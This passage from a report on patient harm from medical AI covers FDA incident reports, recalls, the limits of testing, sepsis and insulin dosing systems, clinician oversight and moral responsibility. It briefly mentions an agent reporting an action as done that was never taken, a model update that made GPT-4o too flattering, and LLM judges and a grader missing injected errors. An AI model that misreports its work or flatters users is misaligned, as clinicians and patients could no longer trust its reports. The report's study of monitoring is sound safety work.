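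The closest candidate for a recorded case is an anonymous report about insulin-dosing software. It alleged that high blood sugar fell twice as fast with the software as it did at other hospitals, and that several patients needed breathing tubes and one died. The manufacturer could not confirm the events. Even if the report is accurate, the designers may have made a bad decision to lower blood sugar that quickly, in which case they anticipated the software's behaviour.

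People were harmed in 10 of the 18 reports that involved a user's mistake or misuse, compared with 33 of the 248 that involved the device. Users' mistakes may be more dangerous, or the difference may come from what gets reported. Manufacturers have to report many malfunctions that hurt nobody, whereas a user's mistake may go unreported unless it hurts someone.

### Injuries during sinus surgery

The most serious recent allegations concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before that. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation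 carried by Tuoi Tre News. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. One had a punctured skull base, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Reports per year involving the TruDi system rose about ninefold. The reports do not include the number of operations, so they cannot show whether the risk per operation changed. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the risk stayed the same. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said no credible evidence connected the system or its AI to the injuries.

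Both stroke patients have sued, but Reuters could not verify their allegations. One suit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. If that is true, the company expected and accepted frequent errors, so this is not a case of unanticipated behaviour.

The same investigation found at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16, that its device had missed only one event, and that no patient was harmed. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound scans, was mislabelling fetal structures. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not indicate any safety issue. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, of which only about 115 mentioned software,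 algorithms or programming.

### Recalls

A manufacturer can recall a device to correct a fault before anyone is hurt, so recalls are a better measure of faults than of harm. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, known as 510(k), which does not require a new trial on patients.

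Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that among 903 devices, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap narrowed once the researchers allowed for other differences between devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped heavily.

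Problems with how people used the devices had been reported at some point for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, compared with 11 for software problems and 10 for faulty output. Ren and colleagues describe these use problems as the most common trigger for recalls, but their data do not show what prompted each recall. *Regulatory insights from 27 years of artificial intelligence* adds that software changes contribute substantially to recalls, which is another reason to repeat clinical tests after an update.

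### Why the count is unreliable

Incident reports often don't show whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. AI may have contributed to the incident in 108 of them, and another 148 contained too little information to judge. Babic and colleagues found that 32% of the reports they studied did not date the incident and none gave its location. Location matters because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

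The reports are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that device naming systems have no codes for AI, so researchers have to screen reports by hand.

Some errors make the count too high. Babic and colleagues describe a case in which a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of the same incident.

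Many more cases probably never reach the database. One reason given in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) is that people may not connect the harm with the device. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it rather than report it.

The reporting duty also applies only to medical devices. It does not cover general-purpose chatbots or, in the United States, most "AI scribes", which listen to a consultation and write the notes. Scribes can leave out what a patient said or invent something plausible. The press has reported cases in which such errors led to referrals for serious conditions that the patients did not have.

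Other failures are visible only across many patients. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, but a report about one patient could not reveal this, because one in five people given that figure should be healthy even if the device were accurate.

### A rise in deaths that one hospital cannot see

Two strokes during sinus surgery attract attention because strokes are so rare in that operation. An AI tool that makes a common bad outcome slightly more frequent is much harder to catch. If 80 of the 400 sepsis patients a hospital treats each year die, a tool for recommending treatment that raises the death rate from 20% to 21% adds four deaths a year.

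The number of deaths varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 8, so even with no change in care the hospital would see 84 or more deaths in about one year in three. Reading the case notes might not identify the four extra deaths, because all 84 patients were very ill.

A standard formula gives the number of patients needed both before and after the change:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

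Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two death rates, 0.20 and 0.21. The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The formula gives about 25,600 patients in each period. This hospital would need 64 years of records from before the change and 64 from after it. Sixty-four similar hospitals could collect the same number in one year before and one year after if they adopted the tool at the same time and pooled their records. If 500 such hospitals used the tool, it would cause 2,000 deaths a year, and each hospital's figures could still look normal.

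Sepsis is a realistic case because doctors disagree about the right doses, so an unusual recommendation would not stand out. By the same arithmetic, a tool that saved four lives a year would be just as hard to notice.

### What is known from autonomous systems in use

There is little public evidence about systems that act without approval. Gaddas, Ben Dhiab and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in hospitals*, write that AI failures have already harmed patients. The works they cite include a 2020 case series about ventilators that made decisions without seeking approval or warning clinicians. A machine can do that by following fixed rules, as a conventional insulin pump does, so this description alone does not show that the ventilators' designers failed to anticipate the behaviour.

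Utah's prescription pilot could provide better evidence. But Perrone reported that doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026, so the pilot had not yet shown how patients fare when nobody checks a renewal beforehand.

A clean record in the supervised phase would be only moderately reassuring. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, with one renewal each, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate 250 renewals would include no dangerous ones about one time in 20. If they found none among the next 1,000 either, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year would approve about 240 dangerous ones. Physicians might also fail to recognise a dangerous renewal if they see no more of the patient's record than the system does.

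The main problem so far has been opposition from doctors. Constantin reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) that the board wants the pilot halted. Federal law, like the state rules Utah waived, does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If the agency does not treat the service as a medical device, the duty to report device injuries will not apply to it. Harm would then have to be discovered in another way, such as through the monthly reviews or by a patient's own doctor.

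A fair assessment would also count the harm that the service prevents. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, says the programme exists because of a severe shortage of clinicians. Without the programme, some patients might run out of tablets while waiting for an appointment, and no database of device injuries would include them.

### Investigating a death

Better investigations would let researchers sort cases with more confidence. Suppose a hospital patient dies of low blood sugar while a program is adjusting her insulin within limits the hospital set (level A3). If her glucose sensor gave false readings, the cause was bad input. If the pump delivered more than the program ordered, it was an ordinary malfunction. If staff used the program on a patient it was not meant for, it was misuse. If none of these happened and the program chose a fatal dose, investigators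 would need the developer's hazard analysis, which lists the dangerous situations the developer identified before release. A failure on that list was anticipated, even if the developer handled it badly. If the failure is not listed, it might be unanticipated, or the developer might have known about it and left it out, so investigators would also need test results and internal messages.

This evidence is split between the hospital, which has the glucose readings, alarm logs and its own policies, and the developer, which has the training data and the history of model versions. Each may be reluctant to share its part after a death, for fear of blame or to protect trade secrets, so they need to agree on access before the system goes into use. They also need to save the exact inputs, outputs and model version at the time, because a language model may give a different answer when run again on the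 same input.

Someone also has to suspect the program. Low blood sugar is a familiar danger of insulin treatment, so a doctor could easily attribute the death to that. Aircraft record flights continuously so that investigators can look for warning signs before a crash as well as causes after one. A hospital could likewise record dosing decisions and review unusual ones even when the patient recovered.

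Investigators need the authority to look beyond the ward where the harm happened. In a hospital's own inquiry, they might find that a nurse missed an alarm but not examine why the program selected the dose or why the alarm was so easy to miss. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body can examine everyone involved, including the developer, the regulator, the hospital and those who trained its staff. It investigates to learn from failures, and its findings can reach other hospitals that use the program before the same failure happens there.

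## Can testing and clinical review catch it before a patient is harmed?

A developer's hazard analysis is meant mainly to prevent deaths, though investigators also need it after one. Engineers and clinicians list the dangerous situations, work out how each might arise, change the system or add safeguards, and test whether the hazards have become less likely. The method misses any hazard that nobody on the team named.

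### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to the AI Clinician, the program that learned sepsis doses from hospital records. Doctors do not agree on the right doses for sepsis, so the researchers chose four decisions they considered obviously dangerous. In the table, "low" blood pressure is an average of about 55 mmHg or less, and "high" is above 95. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

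| Hazardous decision | Times it could have arisen | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, though blood pressure is low | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum dose of vasopressor, though blood pressure is high | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, though blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum dose of fluid, though blood pressure is normal, central venous pressure is high and the patient has already retained more than 10 litres | 9,409 | 37% |

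The records contained 984,269 data points. Doctors made at least one of the four hazardous decisions in 21,489 of them (2.2%). The original AI Clinician would have done so in 20,079 data points. The researchers then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the records matched one of the four descriptions, and trained the program again. They had found by trial and error that 30 points was enough to change its behaviour. The retrained program chose a hazardous decision in 18,929 data points (1.9%), 12% fewer than the doctors and about 6% fewer than the original program.

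So the program kept most of the behaviour that the researchers had identified and penalised. A penalty lowers a choice's score but does not forbid it. If survival and death still earned +100 and −100, as in the original program, a 30-point penalty would offset a 15-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival. The program would still choose a hazardous dose if the records suggested a larger gain.

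A developer could block the listed doses outright, but some patients need them. For example, Festor and colleagues note that doctors may deliberately raise the blood pressure of a patient with bleeding around the brain. They also found that doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and that the records probably included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. The comparison therefore counts some sound decisions as doctors' mistakes.

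Festor and colleagues concluded that the added safety reduced performance only slightly, because the program's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. These figures are hard to accept as they stand, because on the original scale 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived and 0 would mean that half of them died. The figures also come from off-policy evaluation, which has its own difficulties. The researchers did not assess whether patients did better after "safe" decisions, or test the retrained program on a ward.

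A larger problem is that the list of four hazards is incomplete. The retrained program recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than before, perhaps to correct low blood pressure that doctors had left untreated. But Jeter and colleagues had warned that the AI Clinician could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, and none of the four hazards covers a low dose in such a patient. If the extra doses went to these patients, the safety score would not have changed. Festor and colleagues themselves mention other hazards that would have to be considered in a finished product, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure.

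All four hazards also concern single decisions, so a policy that gives slightly too little insulin every five minutes could pass any test of this kind.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Testers can also look for failures that nobody listed, by running the system on a large number of cases and examining whatever it does. How much they learn from finding nothing depends on how many cases they tried. Suppose the system fails in a proportion $p$ of cases, and the result of one case has no bearing on the next. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident, testers find the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

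$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This calculation gives the 1.2% limit for the first 250 renewals in Utah. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure.

One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases, and even a good system may well have one. A system that fails on average once in 20,000 cases is twice as safe as the target, yet it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. Developers should therefore decide before the test what they will do after a single failure, because otherwise they will be tempted to explain it away.

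Reviewing 30,000 cases is realistic for some products. A service handling 100,000 prescription renewals a year would reach that number in under four months if physicians reviewed every one. But a single intensive care unit would need decades to see that many patients with sepsis. It could count decisions instead of patients, but successive decisions about one patient are not independent. If a fault affects everyone with a certain heart condition, a thousand decisions about the same few patients who have it add very little evidence.

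The test cases also have to resemble the patients who will use the system. Suppose 1% of the 30,000 test cases, or 300, involve people on dialysis. Finding no failures in those 300 cases rules out only failure rates above 1% for dialysis patients. A kidney clinic that bought the system because of the figure "fewer than 1 failure in 10,000" could be exposing its patients to a risk a hundred times as high.

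Shadow mode, as in the first British study of the AI Clinician, is a safe way to collect realistic cases. But the patients still receive ordinary care, which would keep correcting their glucose and so hide the upward drift that an under-dosing insulin policy causes. Testers would see a long series of nearly normal recommended doses for patients who are doing fine. To see the drift, they would need a simulator or a closely supervised trial in which the policy controls the dose.

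### Would a doctor stop it?

At levels A1 and A2, a clinician must agree before anything reaches the patient. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 study by Festor and several other AI Clinician researchers, tested this last check on a simulated ward. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors saw six patients with sepsis, all simulated with a mannequin. The doctor examined the patient and the chart, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, and only then saw a recommendation on a screen. The researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

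The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system. Each doctor saw four safe and two unsafe recommendations, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe trials. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the dose. The researchers expected the colleague to reject the dose in most cases, which is a reasonable guess if a senior doctor is available.

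Some other results are less encouraging. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the doctors, showed that these doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but did not spend more time on the AI's explanations or go back to the chart and the monitor to find out what was wrong. A researcher playing the nurse tried to talk each doctor out of one decision about an unsafe dose, and two junior doctors who had stopped the dose agreed to let it through.

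The test was also easier than a real shift. The doctors were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on current patients. The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. They acknowledge that this may have made doctors look better at stopping unsafe advice than they would be in practice. The simulation provides little evidence of how many doctors would notice a smaller error, such as a dose that was wrong by a fifth.

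### Rejecting the unusual

Doctors also stopped safe recommendations, which matters because they lose the program's improvements if they reject everything unusual. But if they accept it all, they will eventually give a harmful dose. The researchers say doctors should respond to this "mysterious oracle dilemma" by thinking critically about each recommendation, but this is difficult when nobody knows the best dose. The doctors in the simulation chose widely different doses for the same patient even before seeing any advice.

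The balance also depends on how common unsafe advice is. In the simulation it made up a third of all recommendations. Suppose it is 1 in 100 on a real ward, and doctors reject the same percentages of safe and unsafe recommendations as they did in the simulation. Out of 10,000 recommendations, they would reject 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 2,870 of the 9,900 safe ones, or roughly 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Many of those rejections would do no harm, since the doctor's own plan may be just as good. But if doctors find that the program was right nearly every time they objected, they may stop objecting.

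### Automation bias

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement should have rejected it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

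Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, so physicians who ignored it probably also reduced the measured difference.

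Some of the gap is automation bias, the harm from being misled, and some is help that the second group did not get. The trial had no group working without AI, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a way to reduce physicians' overreliance on AI. They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

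The researchers produced the ratings by averaging scores from three other language models. The warning could therefore fail if all three make the same mistake as the model they are rating. The physician would then see a green light beside the error, which may be worse than seeing no light.

The trials of written cases and the bedside simulation gave different results. One possible reason is that a plausible wrong diagnosis is harder to spot than an extreme dose. Another may be that the physicians working on written cases had about 12 minutes for each one and could read the AI's answer before forming their own, whereas the doctors on the simulated ward had to commit to a dose first. Asking clinicians to record their own decision before they see the system's would be a simple safeguard, but none of these studies compared the two orders directly. At level A2, it would also take up much of the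 time that the system is supposed to save.

### Using one model to check another

No hospital has enough doctors to read every step that an agent takes in thousands of cases, so developers increasingly give the job to a second language model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) measured how many errors such judges detect. Ghafouri copied runs in which an agent had done a task correctly in a simulated hospital record system, and put a single error into each copy. Six open models then judged the 416 faulty runs and could see the relevant records and the agent's reasoning. For comparison, a conventional program checked the runs against written rules.

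| Error | Detected by the average judge | Detected by the rule checker |
|---|---|---|
| Action for the wrong patient | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 99% | 30% |
| Order, or lack of one, that conflicts with a test result | 78% | 100% |
| Required blood test never looked up | 95% | 100% |
| Reported value that contradicts the record | 49% | 70% |
| Action reported as done but never taken | 80% | 100% |
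| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 95% | 0% |
| All errors | 84% | 71% |

A majority vote among the six judges detected 87% of the errors, only slightly more than the average judge. Adding the rule checker to the vote raised detection to 97%, because the checker caught many of the errors that most judges missed. MedGemma 27B, the only judge trained on medical material, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

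The grading program that came with the simulated tasks accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required blood test. In a real clinic, a levothyroxine renewal without the required blood test could pass in the same way.

Stronger models may make better judges, but the test included only eight types of error, all of which Ghafouri had thought of. The rule checker found none of the wrong codes, presumably because it had no rule for them. The 97% therefore measures how well the combination catches known kinds of error. A judge can in principle detect a new kind, but this test could not measure how often it would.

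Imperfect judges also make it harder to rule out rare failures. If a judge catches only 49% of misreported values, 30,000 runs with no warning rule out failure rates above about 1 in 4,900, compared with 1 in 10,000 with a perfect judge.

### Limiting what the system may do

Hospitals can also reduce the harm from failures that testing misses by restricting what the system may do. Professional rules set out what a nurse or pharmacist may do without a doctor, and an automation scope of practice does the same for software. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how to write one. The hospital divides the work into tasks and places each in a tier according to its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can check the output, and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the patient. Warning signs such as irreversible harm or conflicting evidence move a task to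 stricter review. The hospital then decides who may act on the output, who must supervise, and when a second person must review it.

An agent could fill in the form for a prescription renewal, since that is easy to check. Its scope could require a physician to decide whether last year's thyroid dose still suits a patient with no recent blood test.

Liu and Liu combine the scope of practice with what they call an autonomy safety case, which links a system's authority to evidence from the place where it will work and states the remaining risks. A hospital could not rely only on good results from another hospital with different patients and staff. Their proposal also includes controls to withhold an action, lower the system's level of autonomy, or suspend it when the conditions that justified its authority no longer hold. For example, if an insulin program at A3 loses the signal from the glucose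 sensor, it could switch to preparing orders for a clinician to approve.

*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* points out that a system may become unsuitable when the patient's condition changes, even if its software stays the same. Someone whose kidneys start to fail clears insulin more slowly, so a maximum dose that was safe on admission may be too high a week later. The paper therefore calls for a safety case that covers the individual patient's course and sets out when to reduce, renew or end the system's authority.

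Such conditions have the same weakness as a hazard list if they name only particular causes. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, interviewed patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about an imaginary insulin pump for intensive care. One version of the pump calls a nurse to intervene if a recorded factor, such as a prescription for steroids, which raise blood sugar, makes its standard protocol likely to fail. If nobody has entered the steroid in the record, the pump will not call the nurse about it.

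A stopping condition based on the patient's state is more useful against unanticipated problems. If the program must stop and call someone whenever glucose has been out of range for an hour, it will do so whether the cause is an unrecorded steroid, a badly chosen reward or something nobody has imagined. This works only if the harm shows up in a reliable measurement while there is still time to act. It would not help if the glucose sensor were wrong, or if a sepsis tool raised the death rate from 20% to 21%.

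There is little evidence yet on how well any of these controls work. Liu and Liu apply theirs to documented systems and invented scenarios, and say this does not show that delegated action is safe. They call for independent studies of whether different people classify the same system the same way, how much work the controls involve, and how the controls affect care.

### Changes after approval

A developer may change a system after it has passed every test. In the United States, a medical device developer can agree a predetermined change control plan with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes future changes and how the developer will test them, and the developer can then make those changes without a new application. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), such plans appeared as early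 as 2020. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on these plans among the agency's top priorities for that year.

A plan of this kind suits a developer who intends to retrain an X-ray program every year on new images, but it covers only changes that the developer anticipated. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the performance of generative AI, which produces text or images, may drift even when nobody has made a distinct modification. The company that supplies the underlying language model may also change it, as OpenAI did in an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. The device maker might learn of the change only from its effects.

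The agency raised these problems in a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, published on 18 August 2026. As Lenz describes it, the paper grades risk by how far a function acts without supervision and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The agency considers testing devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with standard examinations followed by a check on real or simulated clinical work. That check could use past cases, shadow mode, actors playing patients, or a study of current patients. The agency did not settle how many cases a developer would need, and asked for advice.

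The agency also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that it has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it in practice. The case for it is strongest where failures are easy to recognise and reverse, because a year of monitored use can supply far more cases than any trial. The case is much weaker for treatments such as those for sepsis, where a small rise in deaths is hard to detect.

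The agency asked whether agents need additional evaluation and oversight. It also asked what contracts and technical controls would let device makers detect and respond to updates to another company's model. Covington points out that the paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as medical devices. Any rules that follow would not cover an agent that falls outside the definition.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the consultation, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that they came from patients, health-care providers and device companies, among others. The agency still had to develop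 its policy. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that its priorities for the fiscal year that began in October include draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on AI-enabled devices in general.

That timetable may slip. The agency published a similar discussion paper on AI in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. Until then it set policy case by case, and it approved the first change plans before Congress had authorised them or any guidance had described them. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way, so the agency may set the standard through its first approvals before it issues guidance.

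## Is anyone morally responsible for what nobody foresaw?

Some harmful advice will get past even good testing and careful review. Suppose a woman in intensive care has sepsis, and her blood pressure is slightly below normal. A program recommends a small dose of vasopressor with much less fluid than usual, and prepares the order for a doctor to approve (level A2). The doctor has rarely seen that combination, but he knows that a trial supported starting vasopressors early and that too much fluid can do harm, so he finds the advice plausible and approves it. The woman's organs fail and she dies. An inquiry concludes that the usual amount of fluid would probably have saved her.

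The patient's family asks who is responsible. The doctor approved the dose but did not come up with it. Nobody at the developer came up with it either, and a program cannot be held responsible.

### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for an action only if the person had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) traces these two conditions back to Aristotle. People who fail to meet a condition through their own fault are not excused. A drunk driver is still responsible after losing control of the car, as is a doctor who does not know a drug's risks because she never reads the warnings.

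In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that neither condition holds for learning machines. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, and so can control it. If the machine does what the manual describes, she is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. A machine that rewrites its own rules while running has no such description. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building decided it.

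Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reduce the argument to two premises and a conclusion. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. When an AI system learns and improves in use without people adjusting it, people find it very difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control or predict.
2. A person can be morally responsible for what an AI system does if, and only if, people can control and predict the system well enough.
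3. So when people cannot do this, no one is responsible for what the system does.

The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to owe an answer, though no person meets the usual conditions.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise fits the lift better than it fits the sepsis program. If the program resembles the AI Clinician, it stopped learning before it reached a hospital, and its policy is a table with one combination of doses for each of 750 patient states. The developer could predict the program's behaviour by printing the table and reading every recommendation the program will ever make. But the developer could not tell from the table whether each recommendation is good for the patients who get it, which is a medical question.

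A language-model agent is closer to what Matthias described, because nobody sees the steps it takes for a patient until it has taken them.

Some philosophers reply that doctors already act without full understanding. They prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and they often cannot say exactly how they formed an overall impression of a patient. Lang and colleagues accept the comparison but argue that it proves little, because although it may show that people hold AI to a stricter standard than they hold doctors to, the looser standard could be the wrong one.

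The second premise is weaker. Ferlito, Segers and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare*, point out that people hold parents accountable for damage their children do, and heads of organisations for results they could not have controlled. These practices don't quite refute Matthias. Neighbours expect a parent to apologise and pay for a broken window, usually without thinking that the parent did anything wrong. The examples show that someone can be answerable for harm without control or foresight, but leave open whether anyone can deserve blame without them.

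A more damaging objection is that people often deserve blame for taking a risk, even when they could not predict the particular harm. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even though he did not know the child would step out. Matthias considers statistical foresight and rejects it, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not rule out an error. That is true, but blame does not require certainty about which cases will go wrong. If a developer knew that three in every hundred recommended doses were dangerous and told nobody, the family could reasonably blame the developer without showing that it knew which three. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this a different point, but it may be the family's main complaint.

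The argument still leaves a smaller gap. If everyone who took a risk with the program did so reasonably, it is hard to blame anyone for the dose that killed the woman.

### Three ways the same death could have happened

Everyone involved knew that the program might do something surprising. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, call the output of such systems "foreseeably unforeseeable". They argue that a developer freely chooses to build a system that influences treatment, and can foresee that some of its output will be harmful and that a clinician will sometimes accept it. They think this is enough for the developer to share responsibility for many of the resulting harms.

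A person who knows about a risk has reason to take precautions, and whether she deserves blame for the harm depends on whether she took them. A doctor who prescribes penicillin knows that a few patients react badly to it, but nobody blames her for a reaction unless she failed to ask about allergies or ignored the answer. Whether anyone is to blame for the sepsis program's fatal dose therefore depends on the sense in which the dose was unanticipated.

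In one version of the story, the developer trained the program on four-hour averages, and it learned to favour vasopressors for people like this woman. Jeter and colleagues warned of exactly this in 2019. If nobody on the team had read the warning, the behaviour surprised them only because they had not done enough research. Smith and colleagues would ask whether a reasonable and diligent developer should have foreseen the harm, and here the answer is yes. The hospital may also deserve some blame if it never asked how the developer had prepared the data.

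In another version, the developer knew that such programs are least reliable when they recommend treatments few doctors have tried. It tested those recommendations as well as it could, told the hospital about the weakness and limited the doses, but it could not know which patient would come to harm. The developer is in the same position as the lorry driver who knows that children run into roads. If their precautions were reasonable, neither deserves blame.

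Nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable precaution for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the argument that nobody is to blame for a bridge collapse if the builders took all reasonable precautions, and that the same is true of AI. They answer that the dispute is about whether anyone can set such standards for AI, as engineers have for bridges. They also object to letting technical experts alone set the threshold, since experts may honestly believe they did all that anyone could expect when a well-informed outsider would disagree.

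Finally, the fault might have had a cause that nobody had ever described and no sensible team would have looked for, like the vase behind the door. Nobody deserves blame for leaving such a cause off a list of hazards. But a stopping rule based on the patient's condition works without a list, so the hospital could still deserve blame if it had no such rule and one would have saved her. Knowing that a system may surprise you is a reason to have safeguards that don't depend on foreseeing the cause, and that reason is stronger when the system is harder to predict.

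Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further. If a military commander or the manager of a car company, for example, puts a system into use knowing that nobody can predict it well enough, they would hold that person culpable for the deaths that follow. They find it harder to say the same of the engineers, who have less power over the decision.

### What the doctor controlled and understood

Clinical writers still tend to place final responsibility with those who provide care. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to a tool that is incapable of ethical judgement, and *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* leaves responsibility with health professionals and their institutions. A program cannot bear responsibility, but that doesn't mean the doctor must take on whatever responsibility a human adviser would have borne in its place.

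Habli and colleagues examine how far a doctor using the AI Clinician meets the two conditions. He can refuse the advice, so he meets both for the final decision. But he has little control over how the program interprets the data beforehand. A doctor might ignore an extremely abnormal blood result as a probable laboratory error, while the program might act on it. Some of the fluid that patients lose never enters the electronic record, so the program could recommend more fluid for someone who is visibly waterlogged. It also takes no account of earlier doses, so it may recommend sudden changes that doctors would normally avoid.

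His understanding is also limited. He cannot see why the program chose this dose, and specialists disagree about how to treat sepsis, so he has no agreed standard to check the dose against. Habli and colleagues argue that if he works out his own answer every time, the program adds little, but if he accepts its answer blindly, he has even less control and understanding than before. They conclude that nobody involved, including the developer and its safety engineers, robustly meets the traditional conditions for responsibility for the program's decisions.

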